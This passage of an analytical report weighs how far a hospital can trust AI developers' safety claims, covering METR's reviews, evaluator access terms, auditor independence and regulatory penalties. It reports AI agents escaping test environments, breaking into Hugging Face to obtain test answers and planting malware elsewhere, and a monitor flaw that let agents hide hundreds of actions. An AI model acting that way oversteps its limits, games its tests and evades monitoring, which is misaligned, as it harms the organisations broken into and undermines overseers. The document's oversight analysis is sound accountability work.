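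### What METR's earlier reviews found

The hospital can also judge METR by its record. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its work, shows five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports in just over a year, not all of them favourable.

The first, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, appeared on 28 October 2025. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave METR both the full and redacted drafts, so METR knew what the public would be missing. METR still had to assume that Anthropic had answered many of its questions in good faith. The procedure would not have withstood a developer trying to game it.

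The second review concerned a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic published that report on 11 February 2026 and sent METR a newer version on 3 March. METR (2026) reviewed both, expecting Anthropic to bring the public version into line with the newer one, so for a time readers could not obtain the text that one of the reviews covered. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the March version and finds that Anthropic generally presented its evidence clearly, though more analysis would have helped in places.

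The third review, from May, found Anthropic's conclusion about automated research inadequately supported. METR criticised the staff survey and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before fully automating it. That objection looks stronger in hindsight, because that autumn METR found a large acceleration at a company where people, with AI's help, still did most of the research.

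METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reached the same verdict. It also raised the less obvious problem that a report with no redactions can still rest on evidence the public cannot see. Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any redactions, but its argument relied heavily on internal tests, internal monitoring and a survey that only Anthropic had seen in full or shared selectively. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to keep this evidence private.

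Anthropic went on inviting METR after the May review, which is to the credit of both. But METR lists no comparable series of reviews for any other developer. The hospital therefore has much less of a record to go on if it buys from Google or Meta than if it buys from Anthropic.

### Checks that a company could leave

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the same exercise in early 2026. According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, METR wrote a private report for each company before publishing its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers the danger that the companies' own AI agents might escape their control, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR used in the public report. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted a redaction.

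The terms also let a company withdraw without any public announcement, so a reader knows that four companies finished the exercise but not whether a fifth started it. The published report leaves out some claims that were unflattering to the companies.

Developers that withdraw silently from an evaluation can hide a great deal. Suppose evaluators invite 1,000 developers and half accept, for reasons unrelated to whether they are hiding a violation. In each half, 50 developers are hiding one. The evaluators find 35 of the 50 violators among those who accepted, accuse nobody wrongly, and all 35 withdraw. Of the 535 developers missing from the public report, 85, or 16 percent, are hiding a violation, so a reader who notices that a developer is missing should be only slightly more suspicious of it than before. If the evaluators had to name the developers that saw their results and then withdrew,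 readers would know about all 35.

The option may have been necessary to get four competitors to take part, and a first attempt with weak terms can lead to a second with better ones. The option makes less sense once the companies have agreed to regular assessments.

OpenAI offered stricter terms that summer. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes how METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. They worked under escort on devices that never left the building. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.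 OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The exercise improved OpenAI's security but helped outsiders much less, because they could not tell how serious the unpublished findings were.

### How the terms for embedded evaluators compare

METR's embedded evaluators started work at Anthropic in October. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish some safety information because criminals or competitors could use it, so it gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoning instead.

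UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission. Only METR is in the top tier so far. If Anthropic removes something from its reports, METR may describe what kind of information is missing and state publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. This goes beyond the terms of the November assessment, which began before the new arrangement and separately from it.

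OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. The agreement with Apollo Research is described in the most detail, and the table compares it to METR's agreement with Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices generally | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice |
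| Material | Internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams | Code, training data, logs and unfinished versions of models, for agreed models, periods and questions |
| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to share information as they would with colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; others only through OpenAI |
| Length | Began in October 2026, on the model of resident bank examiners | Four months |
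| Redaction | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
| Publication | Without prior approval | Two reports with independent conclusions; anything learned from employees needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof |

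The other three agreements are narrower still. According to thezvi, METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was smaller than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's own safety tests and cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire, which specialises in interpretability, will study models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

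Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce also plans to study in 2027 how OpenAI uses its test results to decide whether a model is ready for release, which is close to what the hospital wants to know. But thezvi observes that, for now, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments.

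On 12 September, after Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that OpenAI would do the same, with "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the November programme falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

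OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the access was deep and covered some of the company's most sensitive tools. OpenAI's announcement, in a passage quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, also presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement from September in which AI companies accepted independent assessment. According to thezvi, the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

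Some of these limits are defensible. Slack messages contain personal and customer information, and a remark over lunch can be wrong, so asking for confirmation before publishing it is reasonable. But approving staff in advance is like letting a company choose which files an auditor reads, because the people most worth hearing may be the ones the company would not have picked. Employees can also normally question a colleague without asking the company first. The November terms may be a sensible first step, as thezvi concedes, but they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

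Anthropic's terms are better, but they also have limits. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He notes that large banks get rotating teams of resident examiners with decades of practice. He would treat METR's work as a pilot and watch whether the number of evaluators grows as the models become more capable.

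METR now works inside both companies, which are rivals, and CNA reports that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying secrets to competitors. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its publicly accessible systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A developer could cite such incidents as a reason to keep evaluators on its own premises and equipment, where they can still see a great deal. They are a weaker reason to stop evaluators from talking to staff.

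### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had improperly shared information during an outside safety collaboration.

There is a reasonable case for enforcing such a rule. Developers hold customer data, security details and research that rivals want. If staff could decide what to tell outsiders, developers would have good reason to let fewer outsiders in, and evaluators would lose more than they gained.

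The three researchers see the company's conduct differently. All have argued that the November terms retreat from Altman's pledge and make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in their access. He asked colleagues why anyone was still negotiating after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer.

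Who was right depends on what the researchers shared, with whom, and whether they had permission. An unauthorised leak of security details would justify a dismissal much more easily than a frank answer to an evaluator's question. But as thezvi points out, the dismissals may have a chilling effect either way. An employee who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs over an outside collaboration will hesitate to tell Apollo's team about a problem, even with permission. Evaluators could then read every file and still miss what the staff know. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating in writing that employees may discuss anything within an evaluation's scope without risk to their jobs.

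### Who pays the auditor and who chooses

A company that pays its evaluator can stop paying. METR's *Featured Research* explains that METR is funded by donations and does not accept compensation for its risk assessments, so it avoids the most obvious version of this problem. Developers do give it access to their models and tokens to run them. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, so it could presumably buy many tokens if it had to. But nobody sells access to unreleased models or internal records, and an evaluator that loses this access has little left to evaluate, so METR still depends on the companies it assesses.

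Anthropic accepts part of the principle, saying that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet its list of evaluators includes Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a multi-year partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to bring Claude to corporate clients. Goodfire's position is also delicate. OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information that thezvi cites. The refusal suggests some independence, but OpenAI's interest shows how much a developer might pay for an evaluator it likes.

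A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat gives unusually clear evidence of how much such ties matter, though it concerned pollution and not AI. Gujarat required certain industrial plants to commission environmental audits, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran the two-year trial on 473 plants with the state's pollution regulator, and report it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They moved 233 plants, chosen at random, to a new system and left the rest under the existing one.

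Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians remeasured a random sample of the same chimneys and pipes. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings agreed with the technicians'.

The audit results under the old system turned out to be largely false. Auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. For particulate matter, a common air pollutant, they reported 7 percent of plants above the limit, while repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. Of every 100 plants, auditors therefore passed 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. At best, a clean report lowered the chance of a violation from 59 to 56 percent.

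Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely pass a plant. Many also audited plants under the old system at the same time, and they reported more honestly where the new rules applied, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors. The plants then cut their emissions by about 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the reductions came from the worst polluters, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

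The trial only partly applies to AI. A second technician can check a chimney reading the next day, whereas METR's estimate of Anthropic's pace depended on judgements about which experts can differ. Gujarat also had many auditors to assign, and only a few organisations can assess a frontier developer. But METR has less reason to flatter its hosts than Gujarat's auditors had, because its hosts don't pay it. The trial also introduced several changes at once, so it doesn't show exactly how much random assignment mattered compared with the central fund or the repeat measurements.

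Repeat measurement may be the easiest of these to copy. A second evaluator with the same confidential access could re-examine a random sample of what the first one saw and publish whether it agreed. The first evaluator would know that somebody might check any of its judgements. This would help readers even where the evidence has to stay secret, provided the second evaluator did not repeat the first one's mistakes.

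### Making evaluators easier to believe

Evaluators and researchers have tried to settle what a credible arrangement requires. On 18 September 2026 more than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

- Evaluators control their own reports and disclose conflicts of interest. Developers do not own or govern them, do no other significant business with them, and make no payment that depends on their findings.
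- Developers embed several evaluators with different expertise and let them publish their disagreements.
- Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms of access, and can speak directly to the developer's board. Redaction is time-limited and only protects critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
- Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding.
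- Evaluators have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to meeting these conditions, although its use of Accenture seems to conflict with the first. OpenAI's agreement with Apollo clearly fails the last. The conditions are hardest to apply to redaction, because Anthropic could argue that its November cuts protected a critical interest in intellectual property. The signatories would probably answer that removing most of the best evidence goes too far, but the letter does not specify who would decide. It also protects evaluators from retaliation but does not mention the employees who talk to them.

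Several signatories work for evaluators, which gives them both expertise and an interest in better terms. They include the chief executive of Transluce, who signed in a personal capacity two months before his organisation accepted a much narrower agreement with OpenAI. That is understandable, because an evaluator that refuses poor terms learns nothing, and the developer can turn to a less demanding one. If all the good evaluators refused together, developers would have to offer more or do without credible evaluation. A shared list of minimum conditions could help evaluators refuse together, but so far nobody is bound by it.

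Another proposal is to have someone audit the auditors. Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in 2002 to inspect audit firms' files, after the collapse of Enron, an energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved its misleading accounts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In 2023, the board's inspectors found that in about 46 percent of the audits they reviewed, the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The inspectors choose audits only partly at random, so the rate for all audits may be lower, but 46 percent is still alarming for a long-established profession.

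A similar body for AI could read METR's full 100 pages and announce whether the conclusions followed from the evidence, without revealing any secrets. Inspectors would be hard to find, since most people able to judge such work are employed by a developer or an evaluator. The body would also need legal power to see the files, or developers could refuse it access.

Neither of these remedies changes who chooses the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions leave the choice with the developer, and an inspector of auditors would normally come in after it was made. In 2002 the accounting scholar Joshua Ronen proposed that companies buy insurance against losses caused by errors in their accounts, and that the insurer choose and pay the auditor. Because the insurer would have to cover the losses, it would want an auditor who found problems. Outsiders could also learn from the price of the insurance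 what a well-informed party thought of the company.

Relying on insurers might work well for risks like the hospital's. If a developer's insurer had to pay for injuries caused by missing allergies, it would want somebody to count them. It would work badly for catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for the worst of them and none would bother to investigate losses its policy excluded. An insurer might also prefer to settle a problem quietly with the developer rather than publish it.

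The state could choose the evaluators instead. For about three decades until 2015, a public body called the Audit Commission appointed the auditors of local councils in England, and for much of that time it appointed hospital auditors too. Bank supervision goes further, and Anthropic has invited the comparison. Bank examiners answer to a public authority, and a bank can neither choose nor dismiss them, but it can still be made to pay for their work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which examines national banks in the United States, funds most of its work through compulsory fees on those banks. If AI developers paid compulsory fees into a similar fund, they could finance their evaluators without having any leverage over them.

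Governments that appoint evaluators have conflicts of interest too. A government that wants its companies to win an international race may prefer lenient evaluators, and one that uses the same models in its own departments may not welcome bad news about them. The American government is also unlikely to appoint evaluators at present, since KSL reports that it has encouraged AI companies to police themselves on safety. Developers will therefore keep choosing their own evaluators for now.

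## Developers' promises, their record and the penalties they face

Evaluators see only what a developer shows them. For the rest, the hospital has to judge the developer by which promises it has kept and what it has admitted when things went wrong. This record is weaker evidence than an inspection, but it covers matters that no inspector has looked at, and anyone can collect it.

The value of a developer's record as evidence of candour depends on whether a dishonest company would have behaved the same way. Suppose half of all developers are candid and half are secretive. A candid developer has an 80 percent chance of disclosing an embarrassing incident that nobody else knows about, and a secretive one has a 10 percent chance. Such a disclosure raises the probability that the developer is candid from 50 to 89 percent. But if the victim has already called the police, secretive developers will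 disclose more often, perhaps 70 percent of the time, and the same announcement raises the probability only to 53 percent. Publishing a flattering test score is no evidence of candour, because both kinds of developer would do it.

A promise is informative if outsiders could see the company break it and the company would be harmed by breaking it, because a company that planned to break such a promise would hesitate to make it. Anyone can notice that a promised safety report is missing, but hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it has used a promised share of its computing power for safety.

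### Promises kept, missed and rewritten

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. It dissolved the team in May 2024. Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to that share, which outsiders learned only because staff left and talked.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined a wider set of promises, scoring 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023 using only what the companies had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, but the average was a little over half. On the security of model weights the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means that a company had published nothing to show it was keeping the promise, so some of the 11 may have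 protected their weights well without publishing evidence of it.

Companies have missed several deadlines for publishing safety documents. Lateness is a small fault, but one of the few that outsiders can observe directly. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft safety framework in February 2025, promised a final version within three months, and took about six. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation some weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians then accused it of breaking a commitment it had made at a summit in Seoul, but Google said it had honoured the commitment.

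Anthropic's best-known promise was to stop training or deploying models if its safeguards fell behind their abilities. It made this promise in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of more capable models. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the commitment. It would now delay only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, arguing that a company that stops alone lets less careful companies set the pace.

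The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic made the change openly, which is better than keeping the promise on paper and ignoring it. The change is still a bad sign about the value of such promises, which mainly state a company's present intentions if it can rewrite them before they become hard to keep. Anthropic gave this one up nine months before it announced that it had met one of its own danger thresholds, arguably the situation the promise was meant for.

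Anthropic has also kept promises. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method for defeating the company's filters against chemical and biological weapons. The method was to match the combined efforts of hundreds of outside participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, which pays people to find weaknesses in the filters. In an update dated 19 October, the company reported that it had completed the goal on 6 October. This is some evidence of competence, but it is weaker than an outsider's finding would be, since Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

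Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier developers, alongside its own policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes this to show that a company will, if necessary, submit one document to satisfy the law and keep another "for real". If he is right, the hospital should not assume that the law can enforce everything in a developer's published policy.

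### The incidents of 2026

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The table draws on KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* and Freedman and Hadfield's *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026). Its last two columns are a judgement on the evidence.

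| Developer and incident | How the public learned of it | Competence | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents escaped a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to their test | Hugging Face detected an intrusion; OpenAI attributed it to its own models about a week later | Poor: a monitoring program was not running on the tests, and staff misread warnings | Frank about its failures, though it would have struggled to stay silent |
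| Anthropic: models broke into three organisations, stealing data from one and planting malware in another | Anthropic searched 141,000 test runs after OpenAI's announcement and reported what it found | Poor at first, since nobody noticed for months; thorough afterwards | The best evidence of candour among the four |
| Meta: its Muse model broke into another company | Meta disclosed it in early August and blamed a misconfiguration during testing by Irregular, a security firm | Weak control over a contractor's tests | Little evidence either way |
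| Google: Gemini broke into three companies in May, in one case by guessing passwords | Google disclosed it in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal | Poor isolation of the test | The weakest evidence of candour among the four |

All four companies ran tests that had internet access they should not have had, so the incidents are better evidence of the industry's competence than of differences between companies. Counting incidents would be a poor way to choose between developers, because a company that searches 141,000 records will find more incidents than one that searches none, and a company with no disclosed breaches may not have looked.

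Google's staff may have discovered the breaches late, so its four months of silence don't prove concealment. But if Google would have kept quiet without the newspaper's involvement, its disclosure is no evidence of openness. OpenAI was frank about Hugging Face but delayed reporting its agents' access to Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme. A company needs some time to work out what an agent did, but until it reports, the affected organisation can't protect itself, and the company doesn't bear the resulting harm.

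Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public cannot know what companies have not told it, and that trusting a company because it disclosed one incident means assuming it will disclose the next. They want licensed outside bodies to do the checking. Freedman runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes such bodies, but the argument does not depend on his word. Suppose disclosing an incident costs a company $100 million in lost business, and there is a 20 percent chance that someone else will expose the incident if the company says nothing. Disclosure is then cheaper on average only if the penalty for hiding the incident, on top of the lost business, is more than $400 million. Customers who punish an honest report as severely as a cover-up further weaken the incentive to disclose.

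The same reasoning applies to the companies' decisions to hold back. OpenAI paused parts of its training in August and September, then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to KTVU, its researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's ability against unauthorised behaviour. Shelving the model is good evidence of competence, because OpenAI found the problem in testing before customers did. It is also some evidence of good motives, since a release would have brought in money. But OpenAI acted after months of bad publicity and with regulators watching, when releasing a model that exceeded its authority could have harmed the company more than shelving it.

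Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the automated filters meant to block help with chemical and biological weapons, according to rud.is. Its staff had not noticed the gap earlier, and the company revised its past assessment of that risk upward. The lapse was serious, and it suggests that the company's other safeguards may have gaps nobody has found. Admitting it is stronger evidence of candour than general assurances would be.

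### What Anthropic did after METR's finding

METR's reports of 5 November give a rare chance to see whether an evaluator's criticism changes anything. They concerned a threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains. Anthropic meets the threshold if a model could replace all of its research staff at competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects that AI has helped to double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much as two would have. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR calculated that figures in the report's private version implied a factor of 1.97, although most of the researchers involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

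Zinner compares three versions of the prospectus that Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public. In the first, from 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred, and said it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it stated that it had "made a determination that we have met this threshold". Anthropic based the determination on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

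Companies that mislead investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits and penalties, whereas a misleading voluntary safety report carries much less legal risk. Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a member of the public would have had to read a financial filing to learn of it. The most natural explanation is that the company's lawyers insisted on including it in the filing, which would mean that legal liability led to a disclosure Anthropic had not yet made voluntarily. But Anthropic may still have been finishing its analysis. On the day METR published, co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, in a statement reproduced by ETV Bharat, and Anthropic was still promising to say more when Zinner wrote on 12 November.

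Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop. Under the policy, it plans to record critical AI development activity so that it can spot insider threats from "humans as well as AI systems themselves", and to systematically check its models' alignment. The policy also recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry that Anthropic says it cannot commit to alone. On 9 November, the day before the amended filing, Anthropic released two new models. It tested one of them against the threshold and judged that this model had not met it by itself.

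Larger steps came on 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation and reported that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Amodei writes that no incident prompted it, in a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

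Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same essay. He argued that even a short wait prevents a new model from starting work on its successor immediately, and said that Anthropic might lengthen the period. The gap between the two figures is a fair measure of how much restraint the company will accept on its own.

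Anthropic's delay still showed more restraint than some critics expected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had concluded from the October prospectus that the company would slow down only if the whole industry did, and that it believed it would lose to its rivals unless it used AI to build better AI. A month later, Anthropic delayed a model on its own. METR's findings may have contributed, but outsiders cannot tell, because Anthropic's staff had seen the same data and could have reached the same decision without METR.

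The cost of the delay is also hard to judge. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* puts revenue for the first half at $16.3 billion, which leaves $16.9 billion for the third quarter, or about $7.7 billion every six weeks. If the next model would have raised revenue by 10 percent, a six-week delay would cost around $0.8 billion in sales. Investors did not seem to mind. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, though other news may have moved them too. Outsiders also don't know whether Anthropic would have been ready to start training in November. METR's staff inside the company could find out, and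 their confirmation would make the delay much better evidence.

Anthropic's ownership makes its conduct depend on a few people. Under the structure in the prospectus, Amodei and his six co-founders would control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, while a separate trust would elect most of the board. The founders could therefore keep or drop an expensive promise, and other shareholders could do little to stop them.

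### What the law requires

Most of the promises discussed so far are voluntary, but some duties are now binding and more soon will be. The table shows the position at the end of November 2026.

| Measure | Status | What it does | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Voluntary | Companies agree to internal controls, outside assessment and oversight by a board committee | None of its own |
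| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents; protects some whistleblowers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed in September 2026 | SB 813 sets standards for organisations that employ evaluators; AB 1405 creates a registry | Aimed at the checkers rather than the developers |
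| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Large developers publish safety protocols and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable models assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and secure their models | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
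| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | A bill in Congress | Would require risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports | None until it passes |

The Accord is the weakest of these. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that it calls for independent assessments without defining who may carry them out, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could comply after assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter standards, but the Accord does leave these matters undefined. A public promise can still have some legal force, because American regulators can act against companies that deceive their customers. The federal government's other main instrument is also voluntary. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes an executive order of 2 June, under which developers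 may give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

California's SB 53 is binding, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering events such as deaths or injuries from a stolen or uncontrolled model. It is at least debatable whether the break-ins of 2026 qualify. The penalties are also small for companies of Anthropic's size. The highest fine under New York's RAISE Act is $3 million, which Anthropic earns in less than half an hour at its third-quarter rate.

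European law is stronger. The Commission can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a company for giving it misleading information, which neither METR nor Apollo Research can do. The Act applies to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which signed the voluntary code of practice that accompanies it, and also to Meta, which refused to sign. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, and nobody yet knows how firmly it will use them.

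U.S. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin, both Republicans, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July with support from Lori Trahan, a Democrat. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its requirements would grow with the size of the developer. The original text would also have stopped states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reporting. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan published an outline, but not the full text, of a proposal that would let states go further than the federal rules. Stricter state measures, such as Illinois's SB 315 or New York's RAISE Act, could then survive. Amodei also wants federal law to be a minimum, which is more demanding than what a company would seek if it only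 wanted lighter regulation.

If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in January, it will expire and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both houses in November and that exit polls showed strong public concern about AI. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models, but predicts that divided government will make their scope and timing uncertain. Representative Josh Gottheimer introduced a rival bill on 10 November that would require the National Security Agency to review powerful models before release. It concerns cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons, so it would not address missing allergies.

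### Whether the penalties are large enough

Under the deterrence condition, a penalty works only if its size multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion that skipped a required risk assessment to release a model six weeks before its rivals would face an EU fine of at most €1.5 billion. With a 30 percent chance of detection, the expected fine is at most €0.45 billion.

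Six weeks of turnover come to about €5.8 billion. If releasing first raised sales by 10 percent during those weeks, the company would gain around €0.58 billion, more than the expected fine. The gain would equal the fine if sales rose by 7.8 percent. This somewhat overstates the temptation, because part of the extra revenue goes on computing, and Anthropic ran at a small operating loss in its latest quarter. If half of the extra revenue went on costs, sales would have to rise by about 16 percent before cheating paid.

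A higher company valuation is probably the larger temptation. Observer calculates that Anthropic would be worth about $1.02 trillion at the top of its planned price range. If getting ahead of a rival raised a valuation of that size by 1 percent, the gain would be about $10 billion, some 20 times the expected fine. The Commission might also not punish every violation it detects. If it punished only half, the expected fine would fall to €0.23 billion.

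Fast growth weakens the fine further, because the cap depends on turnover in the previous financial year. Three percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion. National Law Review puts the company's revenue in the first half of 2025 at $1.2 billion, and Observer reports that revenue in its latest quarter was about 12 times that of the same quarter a year earlier. Together these figures imply revenue of roughly $2.6 billion for the first nine months of 2025, three percent of which is $78 million. The cap for a fine imposed in 2026 would therefore be based on revenue less than a tenth of the present level.

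If cheating gained the developer €3 billion and had a 30 percent chance of being detected, the total penalty would have to exceed €10 billion to deter it. The fine provides at most €1.5 billion, so other losses have to make up the difference. Losing access to the European market could be enough. If Europe accounted for a fifth of sales, a year's exclusion would cost €10 billion in revenue, though less in profit. Companies would have reason to doubt that threat, however, because exclusion would also hurt the hospitals and businesses that had come to depend on the model, and they would complain to the Commission.

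Liability is more credible for ordinary harms. If a summary omits an allergy and a patient dies, the family can sue, and Amodei wants AI companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they complied with every regulation. Mowshowitz agrees, but thinks liability is not enough on its own. The victim has to show what went wrong inside a system nobody fully understands, and a company can lose no more than it owns, so liability is a weaker deterrent against disasters whose damage would exceed the company's assets. The family would also probably sue the hospital first. The hospital should therefore write its own penalties into the contract, such as a year's fees if the developer changes the model without notice, and use its private set of test records to detect such changes.

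Damage to reputation has been a weak penalty so far. Less than four months after Anthropic disclosed its break-ins, it completed the largest public offering on record, raising $81 billion. Investors may have thought the incidents minor, or given the company credit for reporting them, but neither explanation suggests that a breach harms a developer much. Hospitals and other large customers could be less forgiving, since they can ask about incidents before they sign a contract.

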